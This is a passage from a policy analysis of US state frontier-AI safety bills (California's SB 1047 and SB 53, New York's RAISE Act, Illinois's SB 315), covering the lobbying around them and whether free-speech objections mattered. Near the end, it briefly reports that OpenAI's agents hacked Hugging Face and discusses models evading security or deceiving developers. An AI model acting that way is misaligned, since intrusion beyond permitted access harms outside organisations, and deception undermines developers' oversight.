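The speech objections had little visible effect on either bill. The open-source objection probably mattered more in California, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the companies' complaints about liability and cost. Both legislatures passed their bills, so the outcomes depended mostly on the two governors.

### The votes and the August letters

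Senators passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, before most of the campaign against it. In July, Fortune (2024) reported that lobbying over the bill had peaked in recent weeks. By the end of August, the Assembly had approved the bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate had accepted the amended text by 30 to 9. Support in the Senate had fallen by only two votes since May. Opposition had risen by eight, but 39 of the 40 senators voted in August, compared with 33 in May, so many of the new opponents may not have voted the first time. The Assembly's margin mattered more, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and 48 votes were six short of that.

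Several California Democrats in Congress came out against the bill between those votes. Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. She argued mainly that the science of AI safety was too immature to write into law and that the bill neglected proven harms such as discrimination and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

She also wrote that small companies had access to advanced models because bigger ones released them as open source, and that the releases would stop if the law held the original developer liable for strangers' misuse. She thought kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems" around AI models, since no entrepreneur would build on a system that its developer could turn off.

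On 15 August eight House members, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, urged Newsom to veto the bill, which the legislature had not yet passed. Government Technology called this an "admittedly unusual move". Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes parts of the letter. The members repeated the argument that the science was immature and added that developers could not certify certain outcomes without undermining users' "privacy rights". Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had made a similar point about privacy to Wiener a week earlier.

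After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still asked the Assembly's speaker to stop the bill. They now argued that if California restricted the release of a dangerous model, someone could release it in another state and Californians could still download it. They said the restriction would hardly hinder anyone building a weapon, but would push developers towards closed models and help large companies keep their lead. This argument assumes that a developer could escape the bill by publishing from elsewhere, which Wiener denied. Lofgren and Eshoo also wanted the state to defer to Congress, although they recalled defending California's privacy laws against federal preemption.

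These two letters make no First Amendment argument, and neither do the passages Roll Call reproduced from the third. The remark about privacy comes closest to a civil-liberties objection. Lofgren and Eshoo even praised the bill's new public reporting requirements, which resemble the duty that NetChoice later called compelled speech.

Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi called SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed", KQED reported. She wanted California to protect consumers, data and intellectual property, but thought the bill was "more harmful than helpful" for that purpose, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

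The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who supported the bill, answered the House members in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024). He pointed out that developers would not be liable for misuse alone, because the bill required only reasonable care to prevent critical harms. He compared the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models to circuit breakers in an electrical grid. He argued that a start-up might even prefer a model that could be shut down, since victims could sue the start-up if it built its product on something unreasonably dangerous. Lessig described the amended liability rule correctly, but he went too far in claiming that nothing in the bill would restrict access to open models, since the bill would have forbidden some releases outright.

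The letters did not stop the legislature, so any effect they had was probably on Newsom. Opponents in the technology industry thought the letters were useful. On 28 August, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, TechFreedom, R Street and four other organisations released a joint veto request, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The text, which NetChoice (2024) published, repeats the House members' sentence about privacy rights. The signers also argued that the law should punish misuse instead of regulating development, that the harms were theoretical, and that nobody could calculate the "average market prices" of computing the bill relied on, because cloud companies negotiate individual discounts.

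The joint letter contains no First Amendment argument, although Chamber of Progress and NetChoice both made such arguments elsewhere. The signers warned that the bill would "chill" investment and innovation. The *Open Letter* against the bill used "chilling effect" in the same commercial sense, alongside a complaint about open source. The joint letter asked Newsom for a veto, so these groups would probably have included the speech argument if they had expected it to persuade him.

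### What Newsom wrote

Newsom (2024) explained his veto of SB 1047 in a message to the Senate on 29 September. After summarising the bill, he praised California as the home of 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which he attributed partly to its "free-spirited cultivation of intellectual freedom". This compliment to the state was his closest reference to free expression, which he did not raise as an objection to the bill. He then mentioned other bills on current risks, such as misinformation and online privacy, before giving his reasons.

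| Newsom's reason | Who had made a similar point |
|---|---|
| The bill selects models by cost and computing power instead of actual risk | The Assembly privacy committee, which backed the bill but conceded that computing power is only a proxy |
| Smaller, specialised models may prove as dangerous, so the bill could create a "false sense of security" | Business associations, by their own later account |
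| The bill ignores whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data | The signers of the joint veto letter, in part, who wanted laws about misuse |
| The bill could curtail innovation | Nearly every opponent |
| The bill lacks an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems | Lofgren and the other House members, who said the science was immature |

In his veto message, Newsom did not mention the First Amendment, open source, the shutdown duty or developers' liability for modified models. He disagreed with opponents who saw no problem to solve and with those who thought California had no role in regulating risks to national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

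Newsom's point about evidence may have come from Lofgren. Her August letter supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used exactly those words to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. Both also used "still in its infancy", but that is a cliché. The longer phrase suggests that his staff had read her letter or something based on it. If so, they used her argument about evidence but left out her paragraph on open source. Lofgren commended the veto the same day but repeated that the federal government should handle the issue (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

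Newsom may have had reasons that he left out of his veto message, but a First Amendment concern is unlikely to have been one of them. That same month, he signed the political-deepfake law that a judge soon blocked and the training-data law that xAI later challenged. A governor worried about free speech would probably have found both harder to sign than SB 1047.

Newsom's silence about open source is less informative. In September he discussed technology policy on stage with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Other news reports of his appearance at Salesforce's conference say he was worried about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on the open-source community.

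Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that he would have welcomed this input while he could still change the bill. That is a good reason to doubt that the defects Newsom cited were the deciding reason for the veto, because a governor who only wanted a better threshold could have asked for one.

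Newsom's later conduct supports the same conclusion. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, keeps the computing threshold and applies whether or not a system is used in a high-risk setting. But it leaves out SB 1047's stricter duties, including the ban on release, which large companies and open-source developers had both fought. His own experts reported between the veto and SB 53, so he may have changed his mind about thresholds. If he didn't, he probably objected more to the stricter duties than he admitted.

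### Lobbying, access and ambition

Supporters of SB 1047 mostly blamed the industry's money for the veto, but the largest figure in the official filings is a poor measure of lobbying on the bill. According to CalMatters (2024), Google reported $10.7 million of lobbying in California from July to September 2024, nearly 90 times what it had spent in the same months of 2023. It paid $9.75 million of this to two associations that advertised against bills requiring platforms to pay for news. The remaining sum, just under $1 million, covered everything else in its filing, which named more than 30 bills as well as the governor's office and several agencies. Amazon spent more than $918,000 that quarter and Meta nearly $366,000.

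Google did not break down its spending by bill, so its filing does not show how much it spent against SB 1047. Wiener told CalMatters that Google's effort against his bill in the Capitol was "not a tidal wave of activity" and that more of it took place online. Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September. Legislators had already voted on the bill by then, so the donations cannot have bought those votes, and Newsom received none of the money.

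Lobbying reports can easily leave out a public campaign. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes a website Andreessen Horowitz set up with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. Transformer, which was critical of the companies, reported that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying against the bill or belonged to organisations that were, though it acknowledged that members do not necessarily share a trade group's positions.

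Trade associations also offered Newsom a way to refuse the bill without appearing to oppose safety. In a separate coalition letter, CCIA (2024) said the signers would support an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps based on the AI Safety Institute's standards. In his veto message, Newsom praised the institute's work and promised to work with others on legislation. His response was close to the coalition's suggestion, but a governor vetoing a popular safety bill would have needed to make a similar promise anyway.

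Personal access could have mattered more than spending, and it is harder to document. Lovely reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, identified him as Jason Kinney. It also pointed to Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor close to Pelosi and Newsom, and to Google's donations to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. These connections probably gained opponents a hearing, but we cannot tell from them which argument worked.

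When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he proposed that a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li develop new guardrails, Fortune (2024) reported. He may have chosen Li for her scientific reputation, but he evidently did not think her open-source objection to the bill disqualified her.

Some observers suspected electoral motives. Both presidential candidates were courting Silicon Valley in 2024, and KQED reported speculation that Newsom did not want to make enemies among people profiting from AI. If that was his motive, he would have vetoed any bill that rich technologists disliked, whatever their arguments, and a single veto cannot show whether that is true. Politico suggested that Pelosi opposed Wiener's bill because he might run against her daughter for Pelosi's House seat. Pelosi told KQED that her view had "nothing to do with elections".

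Newsom may also have needed little persuading. Lorena Gonzalez, who led the California Labor Federation, told the Los Angeles Times that "his favorite word is 'innovation'". If she was right, opponents were confirming what he already believed, and the open-source argument gave him a public-spirited example of innovation that the bill might harm.

### Two partisan accounts

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the supporters' account, based on anonymous sources who had worked for the bill. He thought Newsom's stated reasons were a pretext and suspected Newsom was repaying political favours. His main suspect was Conway, who had donated $200,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election and had apparently lobbied against the bill. He also named two other wealthy opponents, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator. Alexander offered no direct evidence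 that any of them changed Newsom's mind, and admitted he did not fully understand why Conway cared about the bill.

Alexander is not always reliable on details. He gave the final votes as 49 to 15 and 29 to 9, which differ slightly from the roll calls. He also claimed that nobody had opposed SB 1047 for regulating too few small models, but three business associations later said they had held that view during the debate. Their recollection may be self-serving, but Newsom did not necessarily invent the objection.

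His best evidence concerns the economic argument. The day before the veto, prediction markets put the bill's chance of becoming law at 33 percent. If the bill had threatened to ruin the industry, its defeat should have lifted AI shares noticeably. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. This casts doubt on the most dramatic warnings about large companies. It is weaker evidence about open-source developers, since many are universities or small firms without publicly traded shares.

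Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had campaigned against the bill, gave the opponents' account in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024). He credited Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz with organising the community, Tan with mobilising start-ups, and Li and her Stanford institute with reaching politicians. He also thanked Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yann LeCun of Meta for defending openness. Ng had an obvious interest in presenting the veto as a victory for open-source advocates. But he quoted only Newsom's reasons about evidence, because Newsom had written nothing about open source.

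Alexander was assigning blame for the bill's defeat and Ng was giving credit for it, so both had reason to mention a First Amendment campaign if it had mattered. Neither mentioned one or named a civil-liberties group among the people who defeated the bill. Marc Andreessen came slightly closer when he thanked Newsom for siding with "freedom to compute", as Roll Call reported, but he also cited economic growth and was speaking after the veto.

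### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047 than the final law is. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Within days, NetChoice asked Hochul to veto it. By early December, when she had not yet decided, Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

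In December, Hochul sought to replace the RAISE Act's text with language modelled on SB 53, and the sponsors negotiated a compromise. She signed the bill that month on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, a common way for New York governors to change a bill after it has passed.

| Provision | June 2025 text | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
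| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Safety document | Publish a safety protocol | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement on file with the state | Not required | Required |

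The amended Act kept the kind of disclosure duty that NetChoice's Patrick Hedger had objected to, and it added the disclosure statement. Hochul would have cut the disclosure duties if the compelled-speech objection had driven these changes. The amendments did remove the release ban, which a lawyer could have attacked as a prior restraint, but Hedger had not made that argument.

The changes do address some of Hedger's other complaints. Copying much of California's law reduced the patchwork of state laws, his first complaint. Removing the ban eliminated the "unreasonable risk" standard, which companies could call vague, and made developers less responsible for what malicious users might do. These were common industry complaints, so we cannot conclude that Hochul was responding to his letter in particular.

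Removing the ban benefited open-weights developers, whether or not that was the intent. A large developer can now publish a risky model's weights if it makes the required disclosures and follows its own framework.

SB 53 probably explains the form of the rewrite better than any speech argument. Newsom had signed it in September, which gave Hochul a tested political compromise she could adopt without appearing to abandon AI safety. Federal pressure may have made that compromise more attractive. Trump's order against state AI laws came eight days before she signed, and its complaint about a patchwork of state laws was weaker against a law that resembled California's. New York kept its disclosure rules despite the order's First Amendment warning about such rules. The sponsors must have had some bargaining power too, because New York kept its shorter deadline for incident reports instead of adopting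 California's.

### How likely each objection was to matter

These judgments concern whether an objection changed the outcome, which is a separate question from whether it was correct.

| Objection | Effect on the veto of SB 1047 | Effect on the RAISE rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Prior restraint | Very probably none | Probably none |
| Compelled speech | Very probably none | Probably none, since the disclosure duties survived |
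| Open source | Probably contributed, but probably did not decide it | Unclear, though the result helped open developers |
| Immature evidence | Probably shaped the veto message, perhaps the decision | Unclear |
| Cost, liability and vague duties | Probably important | Probably important |

How much the open-source objections mattered to the veto of SB 1047 depends on what would have happened if Wiener had exempted open models completely. Mozilla and Hugging Face might then have supported the bill or stayed out of the fight, and the House members would have lost one of their main arguments. But Google and OpenAI would still have opposed duties on the closed models they sell, and the California Chamber of Commerce had said that no amount of clarification could repair the bill, so Newsom would probably have faced most of the same pressure. The exemption might still have changed his decision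 if he was close to signing, because a veto would have been harder to present as a defence of small innovators.

The conclusions about speech are better supported for California than for New York, because Newsom published his reasons and people on both sides described the campaign in detail. For Hochul, the main evidence is a comparison of two texts, and her lawyers could have privately raised constitutional doubts about the release ban. The best place to look for such advice would be the governor's bill jacket, the file where New York keeps letters and memoranda about a bill.

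## How sponsors and safety advocates adapted

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Wiener gave up on forbidding dangerous releases and wrote SB 53, which makes developers describe how they handle danger. The Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated action fund had sponsored SB 1047, called the new bill a "weaker sequel" in its *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025 and Newsom signed it, so the concessions achieved their purpose. They also weakened the bill, and a year later OpenAI, which had fought SB 53, was asking California to strengthen it.

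### What SB 53 conceded

| Part of SB 53 | Objection it answered | Safety value given up |
|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes its own framework | Nobody could know what a vague state standard required | The state cannot reject weak safeguards |
| Incident reports | SB 1047's first definition of an incident was unclear | Most near misses go unreported |
| Whistleblower protection | A new regulator would have too much power | Contractors and outside testers are not covered |
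| Heavier duties only above $500 million in revenue | Start-ups could not afford to comply | A small company with a dangerous model escapes most duties |
| Public computing cluster (CalCompute) | Regulation entrenches the largest companies | Little, but the cluster needs money the bill did not provide |
| No responsibility for public information | A search engine can find the same facts | A model may repeat a dangerous document to many more people |

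The published framework is the biggest change. According to the California Legislature's September analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants tougher rules, pointed out that a company could publish a framework saying it does essentially nothing because it thinks the risks are unimportant. A large company would probably be embarrassed to publish that, and its customters might object. But embarrassment would be the main check, because the law has no fine for writing a bad framework, only for breaking it.

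The whistleblower rules matter more in SB 53 than they would have in SB 1047, because the state has no inspectors and the final text provides for no auditors. ARI expected enforcement to depend on news reports, tips from staff and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The July draft protected contractors as well as employees. By September the bill covered only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, though California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report a violation. SB 53 does not protect outside experts whom a developer hires to attack its model, even though they may know more about its weaknesses than most employees.

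In *What They Are Saying*, Senator Scott Wiener's office promoted CalCompute as infrastructure for start-ups and researchers. SB 53 still allows the University of California to accept private donations for the cluster, so it did not meet EFF's demand for full public funding.

The exception for public information applies only if the information is available elsewhere in a "substantially similar form". The committee contrasted a search engine that points someone to material on deadly pathogens with a model that combines the material and guides the user through making a pathogen. The exception would probably cover a model that quotes a published paper but not one that assembles a working method from forty papers, although a developer could argue about how similar two explanations have to be.

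### What disappeared between July and September

Wiener had given up the release ban before the bill reached the Assembly's privacy committee. In July 2025 the committee strengthened the rest of the bill by requiring annual independent audits from 2030, when it hoped there would be enough qualified auditors. It also set the first revenue threshold, at $100 million. By September the legislature had dropped the audits, raised the threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

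The final text also narrowed the definition of an incident. The California Legislature's July text required a developer to report any theft of a model's weights, but the final text requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model that can plan cyberattacks, the July text would have required the developer to report the theft within 15 days of discovering it. Under the final text, the developer can wait until the stolen copy hurts someone, when a warning may come too late to help.

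Because SB 53 relied on disclosure, it invited the objection that it compelled speech. Two other changes made the law less exposed to that objection. The July text required a developer that released a model posing a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons for doing so. That duty would have been the hardest to defend as a request for plain facts, and the September list omits it. The legislature also let developers send their assessments of models used internally to the state's emergency office in confidence, instead of posting them online. The committee said the amendments answered "opposition concerns", and the opponents it quoted were worried about trade secrets and security, so any constitutional benefit may have been accidental.

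The sponsors said the bill put the governor's expert report into law, but by September this was only partly true. The experts had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, but the bill used one. They had also written that "independent verification mechanisms are necessary", citing tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cancer, but the bill no longer included any such mechanisms. Both differences made the bill easier for companies to accept.

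Opponents did much of this bargaining in private. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, they mostly complained to Wiener's office, rather than in public opinion pieces, about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. On 11 August OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom in a letter to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI (2025) also said it was the first American AI company to announce that it would sign the European code.

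OpenAI got part of what it wanted. The state's emergency office may accept compliance with a federal rule in place of SB 53's incident reports, but only if the federal rule is at least as strict. The law does not allow this for the European code.

Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that the company also warned legislators they might create the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is California's 1970 environmental review law, which critics blame for decades of lawsuits over new housing. The comparison is poor on one point, because neighbours can sue under CEQA to delay a building, while only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking SB 53's disclosure rules. It works better as a warning that a short reporting duty can grow into a long one.

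Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter that the committee printed, it said the bill would formalise what it and other large developers already did, without the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also argued that without a law, companies might cut back their safety disclosures to compete. This is a plausible public-interest argument, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, because a company that already publishes safety reports gains when its rivals have to.

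Newsom signed SB 53 but did not oversell it. ARI quotes him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois adopted an audit requirement within a year of California abandoning its own. SB 315 makes each large developer hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, two years earlier than California's plan would have. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that most of the law takes effect in 2027, which gives auditors an extra year to prepare.

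Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocate who helped shape the Illinois bill, said that AI companies had been able to "grade their own homework", according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. He expected developers to hire the big accounting firms or small research organisations such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

Opponents doubted that such auditors existed. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Senate Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing in an early draft that would stop his next-door neighbour from doing the job. Legislators then added rules on who may audit, what an audit must include and how to protect company secrets. The state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had asked for changes. The amendments also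 made clear that the bill creates no new civil liability, a concession Wiener had made in SB 53.

CCIA's *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026) proposed that the state first study whether credible auditors exist and which standards they would use. It cited Virginia, which had ordered a study of AI risks, measurement and the possible licensing of private verifiers. The suggestion was a serious one because auditors without an agreed method might check only that a company had filled in its own forms. But auditors may not develop methods until someone is required to pay for them, so a state could wait a long time for the profession to mature.

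Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, argued that audits would drain young companies with few or no lawyers. The audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it would not affect the companies he described. Kudon replied that $500 million was "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. That may be true, but a company with that revenue can afford lawyers.

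According to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026), he also feared harm to open models and told Schweikert that small firms building on them could fall under the definition of a frontier developer. That worry is more reasonable than the one about audits, but such a firm would owe only the lighter duties, and the law has no release ban that could stop a larger company from publishing the model the firm builds on.

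NetChoice's objections are the most revealing because they omit a free-speech argument it had made before. In June 2025, it told Governor Hochul that New York's RAISE Act would compel speech. Illinois's bill required similar disclosures, yet neither *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony* (Bos, 2026) nor *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (Bos, 2026) mentions compelled speech or the First Amendment. Amy Bos, NetChoice's vice president of government affairs, wrote both documents. She used the word "chill" to describe the bill's effect on investment and innovation, not speech.

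Bos asked Governor Pritzker to veto the bill or, if he saw merit in the rest of it, to strike only the audit requirement. NetChoice evidently preferred no law, but its fallback kept the disclosure duties, which was strange for a group that thought those duties violated its members' rights. It may have wanted to save the speech argument for court while xAI's appeal was pending. A simpler explanation is that the audit was the new expense in Illinois, and the speech argument did nothing to remove it.

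In her May testimony, Bos also criticized a proposed ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The enacted law contains no such ban, and she did not repeat the complaint in her June letter.

Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House without opposition. Its supporters did not think the audit was enough. Wisor told Dougherty that the auditor would check only whether a developer had followed its own framework, so a company could do everything it had promised and still release "a risky thing". Illinois had restored verification but, like California, let developers choose their own standards.

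### Why OpenAI changed sides

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315. Anthropic, which claimed to be the first AI laboratory to support the bill, had been fairly consistent. It had offered to support an amended SB 1047 and then endorsed SB 53. OpenAI's position had changed much more. It had opposed SB 1047 and warned about SB 53, and earlier in the Illinois session it had backed a different bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm. Lehane later told WIRED that OpenAI's blanket support for that bill was an oversight and that the company had never supported the liability shield.

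Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called OpenAI's new strategy "reverse federalism". He argued that states could create a national standard by passing matching laws, without waiting for Congress. He listed three acceptable requirements: incident reports, independent audits and a published framework with risk assessments. He also warned states against "mission creep", saying they should leave national-security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI had therefore accepted the duties that three states had already imposed, and was trying to keep states from going further.

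OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and on 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI firms to disclose such attacks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 21 August, OpenAI proposed amending California's SB 53 to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, presented this as a break with the assumption that companies always want fewer rules. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

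The proposal would fill a gap that legislators had widened in September 2025. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, whereas the July draft had also included property damage. A hack that injured nobody might have been reportable under the draft, depending on the damage. Under the law Newsom signed, it probably was not, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

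OpenAI may have learned from the attack. A less generous explanation, based on Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists, is that a leading company supports rules that burden its rivals. Lehane told The Next Web that he wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards. The same article reports his concern that open-source models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind the best closed ones. A strict standard could well slow those competitors. But OpenAI's amendment concerned how a developer supervises its own training and testing, which would burden OpenAI as much as anyone.

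By September OpenAI was also backing four California bills, on independent safety assessments, standards for auditors, children's use of companion chatbots and screening for biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Several of these went beyond Lehane's July list, or at least supplied the auditing standards that opponents of SB 315 had complained were missing.

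### Parents, unions and the speech groups

Safety organisations had few natural allies in state capitals, so they looked for partners with members and voters. They had found several by September 2025, when the register for SB 53 listed the California Federation of Labor Unions, the state council of the service employees' union, an ironworkers' council, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, alongside research groups such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute.

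The bill gave unions three of the 14 seats on the body that would plan CalCompute, and it required that body to consider in its report how to use the existing public workforce. These provisions do not necessarily explain the unions' support, since unions have their own reasons to want protection for whistleblowers and some control over AI.

In New York, supporters of the RAISE Act appealed to parents. On 12 December 2025, more than 100 parents, some of whom had lost children, urged Hochul to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. In a letter published by Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, they said the bill would keep a developer from releasing a model that "encourages self-harm in minors" until it had fixed the problem.

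The parents' letter overstated what the RAISE Act covered. The bill dealt with mass casualties and very large losses, and a chatbot that harmed children one at a time would not normally have qualified. The letter also called the bill a transparency measure without prescriptive mandates, although it prohibited the release of dangerous models. The parents gave the bill a more sympathetic public face, but a week after the letter Hochul signed it on terms that removed this prohibition, its strongest provision.

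Advocates who describe a catastrophic-risk bill as a child-safety bill also make it sound more like the laws that civil-liberties groups already fight. A frontier law that controlled what a chatbot may say to an unhappy teenager would regulate the content of conversation, so the free-speech objection to it would be much stronger than the objection to a duty to test for weapons knowledge.

Free-speech and digital-rights groups oppose many online child-safety bills. FIRE opposed the GUARD Act, the federal bill on age checks for chatbots. In Illinois, EFF asked Governor Pritzker to veto H.B. 5511, which would require digital services to collect and share users' ages and would bar personalised feeds for young people without a parent's consent. EFF called the bill a "massive privacy and free speech nightmare" and said the laws it copied had also angered open-source communities. An AI safety group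 that endorsed such a bill to help its allies would be opposing EFF on one of EFF's main issues shortly before it might want EFF's advice on a frontier AI bill.

There is no proof that this happened. EFF's silence on SB 53 could have other explanations, and Oakland Privacy supported the bill in the same tone as the children's groups. The danger is greater for advocates who join chatbot campaigns than for those who only appear on the same list of supporters as people who do.

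Child-safety groups can also work with the industry. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their rival ballot proposals on chatbots into one centred on parental controls. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), a letter to Newsom that August, supported a bill on companion chatbots and children. Common Sense Media had supported SB 53 when OpenAI was warning against it, but its first concern is children, and it can work with any partner who helps with that.

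Sponsors appear to have made much less effort with the speech groups than with business. The September analysis of SB 53 describes no negotiation with EFF, FIRE or an open-source organisation, and the opponents whose letter it quotes are trade associations. The state's technology department must consult open-source developers before it recommends new definitions to the legislature, but they did not get the clause the associations had requested, which would have freed developers from responsibility for models that others have substantially modified.

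Opposition to federal preemption brought the two sides together more than any frontier bill did. Encode, CDT and Mozilla could all sign the November 2025 letter against preemption because signing committed them only to defending the states' right to legislate, not to agreeing on state rules for model weights.

### Subpoenas and a super PAC

Advocates were also under direct pressure. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it. They included Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, both of which supported SB 53. In October, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena that covered his private messages with California legislators.

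OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that the company wanted to know who was funding it. Calvin said Musk was not funding Encode. OpenAI could fairly ask about money if it suspected Musk of paying for outside support, but it is harder to see why it needed an advocate's correspondence about a state bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, such a demand has a chilling effect, in the original sense of the term, on people petitioning their government. A group with a handful of staff has to spend time and legal fees responding, and legislators may write less freely to someone whose messages could end up in a lawsuit.

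The electoral pressure came from Leading the Future, a super PAC, or a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave in his own name. In November it chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, as its first target, after he announced a run for Congress in Manhattan.

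Hochul had not yet decided on the RAISE Act when the parents wrote to her that a super PAC had begun a "massive campaign" against basic transparency rules. They gave this as a reason to sign. The super PAC's audience extended beyond Hochul and the voters of one district to legislators in other states, who could see what might happen to them if they sponsored such a bill. That warning would deter them even if Bores won.

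Brockman's donations make OpenAI's support for state laws harder to interpret. The company and its president donate separately, and neither is bound by the other's politics. But a legislator who heard OpenAI testify for SB 315 in May 2026 could reasonably have wondered whether the testimony or Brockman's donations better reflected what the company's leaders wanted.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads ARI, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, started a rival network called Public First in November 2025. Anthropic gave it $20 million the following February, so supporters of frontier bills now had an AI company's money behind them too. They should face the same test as EFF, which is whether anyone's position changed after the money arrived. ARI was already asking for tougher rules than Anthropic preferred before the gift, which is mild evidence of independence.

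### Narrow the bill, argue the law or out-organise

The argument for narrowing the bills is that it produced laws. In June 2024 the register for SB 1047 listed 21 organisations that opposed it outright or unless amended. The last register for SB 53 listed nine, though several of these represent hundreds of companies. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton school, told Schweikert that SB 315 reflected a decision to pursue what was "politically achievable", but he worried that the modest standard might become permanent.

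Chamber of Progress still opposed SB 53 after all the amendments, complaining that it penalised missing paperwork instead of real harm. The group had also opposed SB 1047, which did penalise real harm. Calvin told Transformer that some opponents were "just never going to be happy". If he is right, sponsors gain nothing from further concessions to those opponents and should bargain only with those who might switch, as Anthropic and later OpenAI did.

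ARI thought SB 53 was a good first step for a state but a bad model for Congress. It wanted federal law to include outside verification, minimum standards, the power to update definitions and the authority to act in an emergency. Emergency authority would revive the constitutional argument that narrower bills had avoided. An official who can order a company to withdraw a model at once has the kind of discretion that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*, so a statute granting that power would need clear criteria and quick access to a court.

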